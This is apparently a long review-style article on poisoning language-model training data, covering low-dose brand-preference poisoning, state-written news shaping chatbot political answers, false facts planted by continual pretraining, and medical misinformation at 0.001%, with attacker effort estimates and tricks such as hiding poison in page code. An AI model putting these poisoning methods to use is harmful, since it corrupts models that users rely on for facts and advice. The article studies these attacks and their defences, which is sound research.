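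### Brand preferences at three doses

Graf and colleagues took three of the brand pairs from the earlier experiment and promoted Citroen over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, and Pfizer over Moderna. For each pair, they wrote 60 questions with answers that favoured the attacker's brand for a stated reason, such as safety, cost or comfort. They used 40 as poison and kept 20 for testing. Each training run contained poison about only one pair, so the poisoning rates they tried (0.1%, 0.01% and 0.001%) each apply to a single comparison.

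None of their training runs planted a false fact. Elsewhere in the study, they had GPT-4.1 write comments containing false claims, such as that raw pork is safe to eat, but only to test whether the comments would get through the filters.

The models had between 65 million and 1.3 billion parameters, and each trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so the larger models also saw more text. After pretraining, the researchers fine-tuned the models on clean chat and safety examples, without a preference step. The table shows the percentage-point difference in the attacker's brand score between each poisoned model and a clean model of the same size at the same stage. The results are averages over the three pairs, with the poison written as chats between a user and an assistant.

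| Parameters | Training tokens | Before tuning: 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | After tuning: 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 2.6 billion | +3.0 | +9.5 | +18.6 | +1.8 | +5.5 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | 6.0 billion | +4.7 | +16.0 | +20.1 | +3.1 | +5.3 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | 10.4 billion | +6.5 | +15.1 | +19.6 | +4.2 | +2.9 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | 28.4 billion | +11.1 | +17.6 | +20.7 | +1.5 | +2.7 | +0.9 |
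| 1.3 billion | 52 billion | +11.2 | +18.7 | +19.0 | +2.3 | +3.3 | +2.6 |

Graf and colleagues describe the score as how often the model prefers the attacker's brand. But counting wins across 60 comparisons could produce only multiples of 1.67 percentage points, and most of the published scores don't fit that pattern. One caption also uses the term "preference probability". The score may therefore be an average of probabilities rather than a count of wins. A score of 50% is neutral in either case, but a score of 73% might not mean that the brand won 73% of the comparisons.

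Before tuning, the lowest dose seems to become more effective as the models grow. At 0.001%, the shift rises from 3.0 points in the smallest model to 11.2 in the largest. But a fixed rate means more poison in a larger training set, and the largest model saw twenty times as many poisoned tokens as the smallest. Multiplying the rates by the training tokens gives several pairs of runs with nearly the same amount of poison but very different amounts of other text:

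| Poisoned tokens | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| About 270,000 | 65 million parameters at 0.01%: +9.5 | 709 million at 0.001%: +11.1 |
| About 560,000 | 150 million at 0.01%: +16.0 | 1.3 billion at 0.001%: +11.2 |
| About 2.7 million | 65 million at 0.1%: +18.6 | 709 million at 0.01%: +17.6 |
| About 5.6 million | 150 million at 0.1%: +20.1 | 1.3 billion at 0.01%: +18.7 |

In three of the four rows, the two models shifted by similar amounts, even though the larger one had roughly ten times as much clean text to dilute the poison. The number of poisoned tokens predicts the effect better than their share of the data does. Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern for backdoors, but the count model predicts a different result when the amount of ordinary text on a subject grows with the training data.

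There are at least two ways to reconcile them. Larger models may learn more from each poisoned text, which would offset the dilution. Or there may have been too little competing text for dilution to matter. The 270,000 tokens amount to more than 5,000 texts of about 50 tokens each that rank Citroen above Renault, and a few billion tokens of general web text probably contain far fewer texts with the opposite ranking. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because model size and the amount of clean text always rose together.

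The shift also levels off beyond about 2.6 million poisoned tokens, staying between 17.6 and 20.7 points even when the dose rises another twentyfold. Repetition may explain part of this. Each run had only 40 poisoned texts, so at the highest dose the largest model saw each one roughly 26,000 times. After that many repeats, the model has little left to learn from a text, and the test questions gave different reasons for preferring the brand than the texts did. Slocum and colleagues found that varied documents planted an implausible claim better than repeated ones did, so an attacker with more varied material might produce a larger shift.

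It is also unclear how much of the shift comes from the praise, because the published examples name the attacker's brand about twice as often as its rival. A control run on neutral text with the same imbalance in brand mentions would show whether the model had learned a preference or had only become more familiar with the name.

### Less conspicuous text

A filter could easily find and remove text that labels its speakers as a user and an assistant, so Graf and colleagues repeated the 0.1% runs with two plainer formats. One marked the question and answer with a Q and an A. The other had no labels and looked like any two paragraphs of a comment thread.

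Before tuning, the poison's format hardly mattered, with shifts of 17.4 to 20.7 points across all three formats and all five model sizes. These figures slightly overstate the effect of the plainer formats, because the researchers tested each pretrained model with questions in the same format as its poison. After tuning, they asked every model the questions in the ordinary chat format.

In the smallest model, unlabelled poison then had the largest remaining effect of the three, at 9.0 points. Unlabelled poison is the hardest to filter out, but its effect disappeared in the larger models, measuring 0.1 points in the 709-million-parameter model and −0.3 in the largest. The Q and A format still produced 2.2 points in the largest model, close to the 2.6 points of the chat format. An outside attacker could therefore get some of the benefit of labels by posting questions and answers, which are common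 on the web.

Developers sometimes have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. When Graf and colleagues had a model rewrite 300 poisoned documents, the preference claim remained in 65.3% of them.

### What remained after tuning

Graf and colleagues report that retention, the shift after tuning as a share of the shift before it, falls as models get larger. At the highest dose, retention was about 40% in the 65-million-parameter model, 28% and 25% in the next two sizes, and 4% and 14% in the two largest. At the two lower doses, the largest model retained 18% and 21%, so "under 15%" is accurate for both of the largest models only at the highest dose. Retention generally declines with model size at all three doses.

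For the larger models, these percentages correspond to very small shifts. After tuning, the 1.3-billion-parameter model had shifts of 2.3, 3.3 and 2.6 points at the three doses. A hundred times as much poison made almost no difference to the tuned model, although it had raised the shift from 11.2 to 19.0 points before tuning. In the 709-million-parameter model, the highest dose left the smallest shift of the three.

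Graf and colleagues report no error bars or repeated runs, but the clean models offer a rough measure of the noise. Tuning moved their scores by 1.2 to 1.9 points, up in four sizes and down in the largest. A remaining shift of 2 or 3 points is not much larger. After tuning, the most heavily poisoned 1.3-billion-parameter model scored 54.0% for the attacker's brand, lower than the 56.5% of the clean 65-million-parameter model.

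Still, all 15 shifts after tuning in the main experiment are positive, though they are not independent. The three doses at each model size are compared with the same clean model, so an unusually low score for that model would raise all three shifts. The results suggest that some preference survived tuning in the larger models, but they are too imprecise to show whether it would keep shrinking in models of commercial size.

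The scores also don't show what a user would see. Tian and Rizoiu found that how a model ranks two ready-made answers can poorly predict how it uses a planted belief. They trained eight models on false statements about countries' capitals, with 1,000 statements per country. In direct comparisons, the models ranked the false capital above the true one at least 95.8% of the time. In a second test, a player following a fixed rule picked each capital from eight cards, using only the model's yes-or-no answers. Training on the false statements made the player pick the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often.

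A ranking can also miss an effect that appears in written answers. In three model families, some written answers stated the false capital even though the true one scored higher. Nobody has run a similar test on brands, so a 3-point shift in the ranking could correspond to a smaller or larger change in what an assistant recommends.

### Dose, size and persistence

The doses in the two studies were more similar than their headline rates. A rate of 0.1% spread over 100 pairs gives each pair about a million tokens. The closest amount in Graf and colleagues' experiments was the 0.01% dose for the 260-million-parameter model, which shifted the preference by 15.1 points before tuning and 2.9 after it. Poisoning about 0.001% to 0.01% of the training tokens per comparison can therefore shift preferences between established brands, at least in small models before tuning.

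Zhang and colleagues also report that poisoning persists at a total rate of 0.001%, but they tested the lower rates only on their most effective attack, a backdoor that produces gibberish. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) also covers rates below 0.1%, with checks after pretraining and after each of three post-training steps, but its attack also uses a trigger.

The effort a real attacker needs depends heavily on whether poisoning requires a fixed share of the training data or a fixed amount of poisoned text. If promoting a brand requires 0.001% of a training set of 10 trillion tokens, the attacker must get 100 million tokens into the data, or about two million short comments. With one success in roughly 750 attempts, that means posting on about 1.5 billion pages. If about 500,000 tokens are enough for a training set of any size, the attacker needs only 10,000 comments,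 or about 7.5 million attempts. The matched runs above support the fixed amount, but they stop at 52 billion tokens of training text. To settle the question, researchers would have to hold the model and the poison fixed and vary only the amount of clean text.

Before tuning, the larger models in Graf and colleagues' experiments usually shifted about as far as the smaller ones when given the same amount of poison. After tuning, the larger models kept less of the shift than the smaller ones, but Zhang and colleagues found no clear trend with size up to 7 billion parameters. The scale of Zhang and colleagues' charts suggests that some of their models kept larger shifts than the 2 or 3 points left in the 1.3-billion-parameter model.

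The difference could have many causes. The two groups tuned their models on different examples, and Graf and colleagues pretrained larger models for longer, while Zhang and colleagues used the same 100 billion tokens for every size. Zhang and colleagues also wrote their poison in five chat formats, which may have helped it carry over to a sixth. No one has yet tested both sets of poison under the same training setup.

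The comparison with facts still needs runs that plant false claims at the same three doses and then apply the same tuning. Both the false facts and the product preferences that Zhang and colleagues planted survived general post-training on ordinary conversations, though that training may have removed more of one kind than the other. The brand preferences in Graf and colleagues' larger models lost most of their strength, and nobody knows whether a false date or height would have lost as much.

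## Contested political judgements and state-written news

The fullest evidence on contested political judgements comes from news that a government wrote for its own citizens, whereas the brand experiments used text that researchers wrote as poison. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced Chinese state-written news into web datasets, trained models on it, and checked whether commercial chatbots describe the Chinese government more favourably in Chinese than in English. They think the influence on those chatbots has so far been unintentional. The mechanism still resembles untriggered poisoning, because a text has the same effect on training whatever its writer intended.

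### Training a model on scripted news

Chinese authorities send newspapers scripts for some articles, and both party and commercial papers print them. Waight and colleagues had a collection of about 530,000 such articles from 2012 to 2022. They used part of it in a controlled experiment on Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta whose training data contained very little Chinese text and probably almost no Chinese state news.

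The researchers gave copies of the model further next-token training on one of three sets of Chinese text. The first contained scripted articles, and the second contained unscripted articles from state-controlled newspapers with the same mix of broad topics, years and lengths. The third contained general web pages from CulturaX, a public training dataset, excluding pages that shared much wording with state news. They saved each copy after every 6,400 examples, up to 64,000. They then fine-tuned every saved copy, and the original model, on the same 6,706 instructions, mostly in English, so that the models would answer questions.

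The main test used 144 prompts in Chinese about China. Almost all called for a judgement, such as whether the courts are trustworthy or whether Mao Zedong did more good than harm. For each prompt, GPT-4o compared the original model's answer with that of a copy given extra training, and picked the one more favourable to China. After the copy was trained on 6,400 scripted examples, GPT-4o picked its answer almost 80% of the time, compared with about half the time if the training had changed nothing.

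Each example contained at most 512 tokens, so the 6,400 examples totalled at most 3.3 million. Slocum and colleagues typically needed a comparable amount to plant a false claim. However, their test required models to assert a particular falsehood, while a slightly kinder description of a court is enough to win one of these comparisons.

A win rate also doesn't measure how far the answers moved. When GPT-4o rated each answer on its own as positive or not, scripted news again had the largest effect, and some answers reversed completely. The table gives paraphrased answers to the question "Is China an autocracy?"

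| Extra training | Answer after 64,000 examples |
|---|---|
| None | Yes, with power concentrated in the central government |
| General Chinese web pages | Yes, a unitary state under Communist Party leadership |
| Unscripted state-controlled news | No, a socialist state with a hybrid system that separates party and government |
| Scripted state news | No, a democracy whose socialist system reflects "people's democracy" |

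The answer from the model trained on scripted news depends on the party's definition of democracy. Records of events can't refute that definition, because the dispute is over what the word should mean. The claim that party and government are separate is easier to check, and it is hard to reconcile with a constitution whose first article affirms the party's leadership.

The conclusion that scripted news had the strongest effect rests only on averages over many prompts. Single answers are a poor guide to the effects of the three sets of text. When asked whether Chinese local elections are fair and just, the original model already said that they were, to a certain extent. The model trained on general web pages agreed without reservation and described a multi-party system. The model trained on unscripted news from state-controlled papers also called the elections fair but was less favourable,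 adding that candidates need government approval.

### How much of the shift came from state text

All three sets of text, including the general web pages, made the model more favourable to China, so part of the shift came from training on Chinese text of any kind. People writing in Chinese may describe China more favourably than people writing in English. The web pages also still reflected state influence, because the researchers could remove the state's own wording but could not restore criticism that censors had deleted or that writers had never dared to publish.

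The gap between scripted and unscripted news is better evidence that the state's text had an effect of its own. But the matching used topic groups as broad as business and finance, so the scripted articles may have covered more flattering events as well as describing them in more flattering terms.

The model's lack of Chinese also matters because its prior on these questions, at least in Chinese, came from little text rather than from a balance of views. The same news changed its English answers less, perhaps because Llama 2 had already been trained on a great deal of English text about China, which competed with the new text, or perhaps because training in one language carries over only partly to others. The effect was stronger in traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many characters with the news text, than in Korean, which shares fewer. The experiment can't separate the two explanations.

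Waight and colleagues repeated the experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model that Meta trained on several times as much text as Llama 2. Scripted news again made the model's answers about China more favourable, and the effect carried over to some extent to other languages. The result is therefore not limited to Llama 2, though a model already trained on a large and varied body of Chinese text might still respond differently.

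One of the paper's reviewers objected that the researchers had trained a small model on almost nothing but propaganda, whereas commercial developers mix it with neutral and critical text. The researchers replied that their other two sets were not scripted propaganda, and that state text makes up a large share of the Chinese web's content on sensitive subjects. They accepted that the experiment shows only a plausible mechanism. The order of training may also have exaggerated the effect, because the Chinese documents came at the end of pretraining and models tend to retain text from late in training better than earlier text.

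The language of post-training affected how much of the slant remained. When the researchers fine-tuned on the same instructions translated into Chinese, the shift was smaller for all three sets of text. A developer who post-trains a model thoroughly in Chinese might therefore see less of the effect than the main experiment suggests.

The experiment had no matching set of checkable questions, so the 80% figure shows that political judgements can shift after a modest amount of training, but it can't show whether facts would have shifted less. The saved models would make this fairly easy to test. Researchers could look for dates or figures on which the scripted articles contradict an independent record, then ask the same models about them.

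### State text in ordinary training data

To see how much state text reaches real training sets, Waight and colleagues searched the 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX for long stretches of text that also appeared in scripted news or in articles from a state-run study app. They found matches in 1.64% of the documents. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3.28% to 23.98%, depending on the search term. Among documents about football or the weather, it was close to the overall rate.

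Commercial developers don't publish their training data, so the researchers tested for memorisation by giving five commercial models the first half of phrases typical of state news. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of these phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from other Chinese web pages. Their training data therefore probably included some of this news.

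Only about 12% of the matching documents in CulturaX came from websites that the researchers could identify as Chinese government or news sites. Most were other pages that had copied or absorbed some of the wording, which makes state text hard to remove by blocking its publishers. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes filtering Russian state propaganda from a multilingual model's training data, and points to a list of restricted websites from Latvia's media regulator. A similar list for China would leave most of the copied text in place.

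A larger survey also shows the difference between counting publishers and counting copied text. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) used the web addresses of state-media outlets to collect 118 million of their articles from the FineWeb datasets. By that measure, state media supplied only 0.2% of the Chinese pages. The two studies used different datasets and lists of outlets, but one would expect the lower figure if most state wording spreads through other people's websites.

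### Repetition and missing criticism

Waight and colleagues suggest that an institution influences a model most when it produces a lot of text on a subject, phrases its main ideas consistently, and writes in a language with little other training data and few speakers elsewhere. They did not test these conditions separately, but the count model described earlier helps explain why they might matter.

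Suppose a dataset contains 50 pages that praise a leader and 50 that criticise the same leader. If censors remove 40 of the critical pages, the share of praise rises from 50% to 83%. The leader's supporters would have to add 200 pages of praise to reach the same share without removing anything.

Evidence from state media may overstate what an ordinary attacker could achieve on a contested question, even with just as many pages, because a government that controls its media can suppress opposing views as well as publish its own. A printer maker, for example, can flood the web with praise for its products but can't delete its rivals' good reviews.

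Consistent wording could also help. Critics of a government make different complaints in different words, while newspapers that follow a script repeat the same few phrases, so each official phrase appears in the training data far more often than any single criticism. Krestnikov's results with consistent and random errors support part of this reasoning. But Slocum and colleagues found that varied documents worked better for implausible claims, so the most effective text may repeat the same claim in varied wording rather than follow a strict script.

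Criticism can also disappear from training data without anyone censoring it. Li, Haider and colleagues divided state media into editorially independent outlets, such as the BBC, and outlets under government control. In English web data, the controlled outlets' share of state-media pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Part of the increase came from controlled outlets publishing more pages from 2016 onwards. The share rose sharply after 2024 because many independent publishers blocked web crawlers and their pages largely disappeared from the data. The researchers applied their 2025 classification of outlets to every year, but the 2022 version gives a similar rise, from 33% to 82%.

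All state media together still made up only 0.2% to 0.6% of the English pages. The share can be much larger in languages with less text on the web, reaching 17.8% for Uyghur, 8.3% for Turkmen and 7.8% for Belarusian. These counts include every government's outlets, so the pages don't all favour the same government. But with so few other sources, one well-funded outlet could supply much of what a model learns about politics in that language.

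### The same chatbot in two languages

If state news influences commercial models, their answers about China should be more favourable in Chinese than in English. Waight and colleagues put the same questions to GPT-3.5 in both languages, then translated the answers so that raters could not tell which language each had come from. The nine raters judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable 75.3% of the time on questions about China and 52.8% of the time, close to chance, on other questions.

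When GPT-4o and Claude Opus judged the answers, the pattern also appeared in other models and in real users' questions about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. It was stronger in the larger models. The Chinese answer was more favourable in 84.0% of comparisons for GPT-4o, compared with 72.6% for GPT-3.5, and in 88.2% for Claude Opus, compared with 68.8% for the smaller Claude Sonnet. In Graf and colleagues' experiments, however, larger models kept less of a planted brand preference after tuning. These figures don't contradict that result, because commercial models differ in much more than size, but they give no reason to expect political slant to fade as models grow.

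These models are now old. The researchers report that they repeated the main comparisons on newer ones and obtained the same results.

An audit extended the comparison from China to 37 other countries. At least 70% of the speakers of each country's national language live in that country, so its media probably supply much of the text in that language. The models tended to describe governments more favourably in the national language than in English when the country had less press freedom. In the countries with the freest press, the answers differed little or were slightly less favourable in the national language.

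Countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways, so a correlation can't isolate the effect of their media. When the researchers used the same languages to ask about the United States or China, the relationship with press freedom mostly disappeared. This makes a general effect of language less likely, and the cause seems to be specific to what people write about their own government.

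Not every political answer changes with the language, however. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine models on 24 political issues with five ways of changing the prompt. Switching the language was particularly effective at changing the models' positions, but on many issues they kept the same position. Models evidently have strong priors on some contested judgements, even though no factual record could settle them.

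### Political leanings in ordinary text

Training text may also influence political answers when no government coordinates it. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) compared the training data of three open model families with the political positions in the models' answers. They sampled documents and counted how many supported or opposed each of eight broad policies, on subjects such as migration, welfare and the environment. They then prompted the models to agree or disagree with 239 political statements, repeating each one 2,160 times with different wordings and instructions.

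The models' positions closely followed the balance of the documents. The average correlation was 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect match, and the link was already strong in most of the models before post-training. But each correlation rests on only eight policies. The pretraining datasets were also very similar in political balance, with an average correlation of 0.96, so a model's positions would match a dataset it wasn't trained on nearly as well as its own. Ceron and colleagues caution that the association they found does not establish causation.

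Their results give some idea of how priors vary between contested questions. Most of the datasets and models leaned clearly towards environmental protection and a larger welfare state, but had only a weak leaning on law and order. If the count model is right, a modest amount of added text would change more answers on law and order than on the environment. The study did not test this, and the amount of existing text on each subject would also matter.

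*User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) tests experimentally whether the text itself matters. The researchers trained copies of the open model Qwen3-8B on political articles from either Wikipedia or Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that the company xAI generates with its Grok model. They then had the models debate simulated users and recorded how often each model adopted the user's position. The original model and the one trained on Wikipedia were more receptive to users on the left. Training on Grokipedia made the model more receptive to users on the right instead.

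Only the training text differed, so the reversal is good evidence of a causal effect. But it concerns how readily a model gives way to different users, which is not quite the same as its answer when someone simply asks for its view.

### Vaccine schedules

Waight and colleagues came closest to testing checkable questions in a study of childhood vaccination. They asked three commercial models, in the main languages of 59 countries, how many months old a child should be for a given dose of a vaccine. They then compared the answers with each country's official schedule, for 1,128 combinations of country and dose. Like state media, health ministries publish standard wording that other websites copy, but here the text is official advice with no political slant.

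The models mostly gave the American schedule, whatever the language (64.8% to 77.8% of cases, depending on the model). This is partly because many countries recommend the same ages as the United States. But even where the local schedule differed, the models gave the American age in 50.8% to 68.8% of cases.

Local text still had some influence. When a country's schedule for a dose differed from the United States', GPT-4o gave the country's own schedule about 8% of the time if 60% of the language's speakers lived there, and about 17% of the time if 98% did. The researchers take this as a sign that official text has more influence when a language is spoken mainly in one country.

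This 17% isn't directly comparable with the 75.3% for political judgements, so it doesn't show that local text influences factual answers less. A political answer only had to be the more favourable of two, which would happen half the time by chance, while a vaccine answer had to match an exact number of months. The vaccine questions also didn't name a country. The model's only clue to which schedule the user wanted was the language of the question, so the American age could be correct but for the wrong country. The results suggest that a widely repeated answer can displace a local one even on a checkable subject. But none of the official schedules was false, so the results don't show how much text it would take to make a model give an age that no country recommends.

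## Well-known facts trained against false text

Under the count model, a false page about the capital of France competes with every page that names Paris as the capital, and the two answers become equally likely only when the false pages match the true ones in number. A page that says the capital is Marseille also fits badly with pages that place the president's residence, the national assembly and the foreign embassies in Paris, even if those pages never mention a capital. To make the false claim consistent with the rest of the training text, an attacker would also have to add false text about where these institutions are.

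This protection should grow as a model trains. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* found a link early in pretraining between how often a fact occurs and how reliably the model recalls it, and this link became stronger over time.

### Outnumbering the truth

Krestnikov trained small models on a mixture of correct and incorrect solutions to math problems. When 60% of the solutions followed one consistent false rule, the models preferred the false solution in 72% of comparisons. When 80% did, the models preferred it in 90%.

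Scattered errors had much less effect. In one set of runs, each problem came with one correct solution and four different random errors, so a model that reproduced these frequencies would assign the correct solution a probability of 20%. The largest model assigned it 36.1%.

An attacker can change a fact and also the facts that follow from it. Krestnikov swapped the names in 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs according to one fixed list, so that every France became Japan and every Paris became Tokyo. Models trained on equal amounts of original and altered text preferred the original in only 45.9% to 48.7% of comparisons. But these models started with no knowledge of the world, so only the original half of the mixture contradicted the altered paragraphs. A model that had already been trained on other text about France would have had more evidence against them.

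Facts that come up often in training can also be harder to override with a false statement in the prompt. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers gave models a false capital, such as London for Poland, and then asked for the capital. The models were more likely to give the memorised capital when their training data mentioned the country often. In the newer paper's own tests, this effect varied between models, and rewording the question could substantially change how much a model relied on its memory.

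### Fifty-two facts at four doses

Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka tested well-known facts directly in *Layer of Truth*. They applied continual pretraining, which is further next-token training on new text, to four finished Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Developers use continual pretraining to keep models up to date.

The researchers chose 52 facts, many of them from a published set of general-knowledge questions, and paired each with a plausible false answer. The false answers included tiger for the fastest animal, 1922 for the end of the First World War and 8 for the square root of 49. They wrote the true and false versions in the style of social media posts, encyclopedia entries, news stories, forum comments and academic prose, and varied the share of false texts from 10% to 100%. Each run used four texts per step for about 12,000 steps, or roughly 900 texts per fact if the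 texts were divided equally.

| Share of texts that were false | False answers | False answers among those that chose a side |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% | about 7–14% |
| 50% | 27–33% | about 36–51% |
| 90% or 100% | over 55%, up to about 64% | about 73–98% |

Typically 25% to 35% of the answers matched neither version. The last column excludes these answers and is a rough calculation from the published ranges. With them excluded, the share of false answers roughly tracks the share of false text, as the count model predicts for a model trained long enough on one set of texts. Larger models were no more resistant, and the largest had the highest rate of false answers.

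The paper's abstract is less precise than these figures. It groups 50% to 100% together as "moderate" poisoning that flips over 55% of responses, but at 50% the models gave the false answer only about half that often. The abstract of an earlier workshop version went further and described flips after minimal exposure. But when a tenth of the text was false, fewer than 10% of answers matched the planted falsehood, and some of those may have been ordinary mistakes. Before any poisoning, for example, one of the models answered "no" when asked whether a puck is the rubber object that hockey players hit.

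These percentages are not comparable with poison rates in pretraining. The new training text covered only the 52 facts, so a 10% dose means that one in ten texts about each fact was false. A tenth of everything written on the web about the capital of France would be a huge number of pages but a tiny share of the web.

The true texts in the mixture also matter. In the 10% runs, the model trained on about 800 new true texts and about 90 false ones for each fact. In the 100% runs there were no new true texts, so the only protection came from what the model had learned in its original training. That training must have stated many times that Paris is the capital of France, but those pages were no longer in the data to counter the false texts. The contrast suggests that true text protects a fact mainly while the model is still training on it. If so, a developer who mixes older text into an update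 would keep some of the protection.

*How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) reports much more damage at the same 10%. GPT-4o lost a great deal of accuracy and safety when that share of its fine-tuning data was incorrect, and it became severely unreliable once less than half the data was correct. The two results may differ because Churina and colleagues counted only answers that repeated one particular falsehood, whereas training on wrong answers across a whole field could teach a model to answer badly in general.

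### Sudden flips and gradual scores

Churina and colleagues saved the models at intervals during training and found that the share of questions on which a model favoured the false answer tended to stay level for a long time and then jump. When all the text was false, a shift became visible after about 1,000 steps. The researchers equate this with about 100,000 tokens, but their settings allowed up to 1,024 tokens per step, so the true number could be as high as a million.

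Some of this suddenness may come from counting which answer the model prefers. Even if the log-odds of the true answer fall steadily, the preferred answer changes all at once when they cross zero. The researchers also published average scores for the first token of each answer, which seem to change more gradually. In the 3-billion-parameter model trained only on false text, the true answer led by 0.5 after 100 steps, then trailed by 4.8 after 1,161 steps and 7.3 after 11,610. About two thirds of the change came in the first tenth of training, as expected if a model learns less from text it already predicts well. But three measurements can't rule out a jump between them.

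The final averages also depended on how much of the text was false. When half was false, the true answer ended 1.5 behind, and when a tenth was false, it stayed 3 to 4 ahead.

The researchers then looked for signs that the true answer survived inside the poisoned models by estimating which answer each successive layer favoured. On the question about the fastest animal, the poisoned model still favoured the cheetah two thirds of the way through its 36 layers and switched to the tiger only near the end. When at least half the text was false, the average across all 52 questions showed the same late switch, but in the middle layers the pattern varied across questions and the average was close to zero.

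In another test, the researchers copied internal activations from a clean version of the model into the poisoned one, which restored the correct answer in up to 56.8% of cases. This helps locate the damage, but it doesn't show that the poisoned model still stored the fact, because the copied activations could have carried the clean model's answer.

### Did the best-known facts move most?

Churina and colleagues report that concrete, high-frequency facts shifted most, while specialised and time-specific facts were comparatively stable. This seems to contradict the idea that repetition protects a fact.

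The evidence for this is thin. It is a list of the questions that did best and worst in nine training setups. The paper identifies these questions only by number and doesn't report how often each fact occurs in ordinary text. Two of the numbers match questions that the paper discusses elsewhere. The question about the fastest animal is among the best in all nine setups, and the one about the hockey puck is among the worst in seven. Both facts are concrete and familiar, so familiarity can't explain the difference in their results.

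The ranking also seems to conflict with another of the paper's results. In the detailed analysis of the cheetah question, the false answer finished 11.5 ahead, a larger lead than the average of 7.3 in the run trained only on false text. The two analyses score answers differently, which may explain the conflict, but it is hard to say from this evidence which facts were most resistant.

The puck may have been easy to replace with a ball because the false version is nearly true. Some of the false texts describe street hockey, in which players often hit a ball. These texts conflict with little else the model has learned, and Slocum and colleagues also found plausible falsehoods easier to implant. "Ball" is also a much more common word than "puck", which may have given it an advantage before training began.

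Even if famous facts did shift further, they wouldn't necessarily be easier to overturn. Under the count model, a famous fact with few false versions in circulation could shift a long way and still remain the language model's answer.

### Explaining a false answer

If a fact's connections protect it, a poisoned model should have trouble explaining the false version. Churina and colleagues gave the models their own false answers and asked for the reasoning. Early in training, the models produced fluent explanations. The 7-billion-parameter model explained that helium has the atomic number 4 because it has four protons, although an atom with four protons is beryllium. It justified 5 × 6 = 25 by saying that adding 5 to itself six times gives 25. However, a clean model might also have defended these answers, since they were already in the prompt.

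With more training, the false answers remained but the explanations became incoherent. The 3-billion-parameter model still named Marseille as the capital of France, but instead of explaining the answer, it wrote something like a tourist's question about which neighbourhood to stay in.

The control experiment suggests that the narrow training material caused the broader damage, though the researchers attribute it to the false content. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, the 3-billion-parameter model fell from 52.9% to averages between 36.7% and 40.8% after poisoning, a loss of about 12 to 16 percentage points. A model of the same size given the same training on unpoisoned text lost about 15 to 17 points. The 7-billion-parameter model lost 21 to 27 points, but it had no such control.

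The planted answers carried over only partly to Russian. When answering questions in Russian, the models gave fewer correct answers than before, but they were more likely to give an answer that was neither the correct one nor the planted one. Russian text about the same facts may have weakened the effect of the false text, though the models may simply have been worse at Russian.

### Medical misinformation at 0.001%

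Alber, Yang and colleagues found harm from false medical text at a far lower dose in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025). They simulated an attack on the Pile, a widely used collection of training text that includes medical research from PubMed, by replacing some of its text with misinformation written by a language model. The team produced 150,000 false medical articles within 24 hours, according to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*.

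The 60 medical topics the researchers considered already appeared often in existing text, averaging well over 200,000 mentions each, according to an Ars Technica report reposted as Kowatek's *It's remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs*. Replacing even half a percent of those mentions would take substantial effort, so the researchers looked for the smallest amount of vaccine misinformation that still had an effect. More than 10% of the model's answers contained wrong information when the misinformation made up 0.01% of the training data, and more than 7% did when it made up 0.001%.

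Clean models make medical mistakes too, so the increase over a clean model is a better measure of the poison's effect than the raw figures. Futurism quotes the paper as saying that replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, increased harmful content by 4.8%. The attack took 2,000 articles of about 500 tokens each. The 4.8% figure could mean percentage points or a rise relative to the clean model, which would be far smaller. A medical review, *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, describes the test prompts as adversarial. If so, the increase in answers to ordinary patients might be lower.

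The medical study used a million tokens of poison, which is about what each pair received when Zhang and colleagues planted their false facts, and at the lower end of what Slocum and colleagues needed to implant one false claim. That amount is not unusually small. The study's percentage of poison is striking partly because its training set was large.

The medical test was also easier for an attack to pass than a test of one fact. In *Layer of Truth*, a model counted as flipped only if it reversed its answer on the capital of France, whereas a medical answer counted against the model if it contained anything harmful. An answer about vaccines can make many claims, and one may be wrong while the rest are right.

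Most of the 200,000 mentions of a topic may also offer little protection, because only the pages that address a false claim compete directly with the articles that make it. A page that gives a clinic's vaccination hours, for example, mentions vaccines but doesn't contradict the claim that they cause a particular illness.

Ars Technica reports that training on misinformation also made the models less reliable about medicine in general, not just the targeted topics. This is hard to explain by false statements outnumbering true ones, since the false statements were about other topics. The models may have learned to write more like an unreliable medical page, just as GPT-4o may have learned to answer badly from incorrect fine-tuning data.

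The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on the usual benchmarks, so these tests did not reveal the harm. Churina and colleagues' poisoned models also mostly kept their scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. A benchmark samples a few questions from a wide field, so it can easily miss a false answer on one subject. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* concludes that hospitals and developers shouldn't rely on benchmark scores as their main sign of safety and should also test models against deliberate misinformation.

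An attacker could also hide the articles. NYU Langone, the medical centre where the team works, describes how the researchers put fake articles in a web page's code, where a crawler could collect them but human visitors wouldn't see them. One of the fake articles described a study on the safety of opening a patient's skull without anaesthesia. Hackaday's *examining the vulnerability of large language models to data poisoning* (2025) reports that neither adjustments after training nor letting the model look up documents before answering fixed the poisoned models.

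### Screening answers against a medical database

Alber and colleagues had more success checking the model's finished answers. Their program compares the medical statements in an answer with biomedical knowledge graphs, which are databases of relations between medical terms, such as which drug treats which disease. It works with any model, runs almost in real time and doesn't need specialised hardware.

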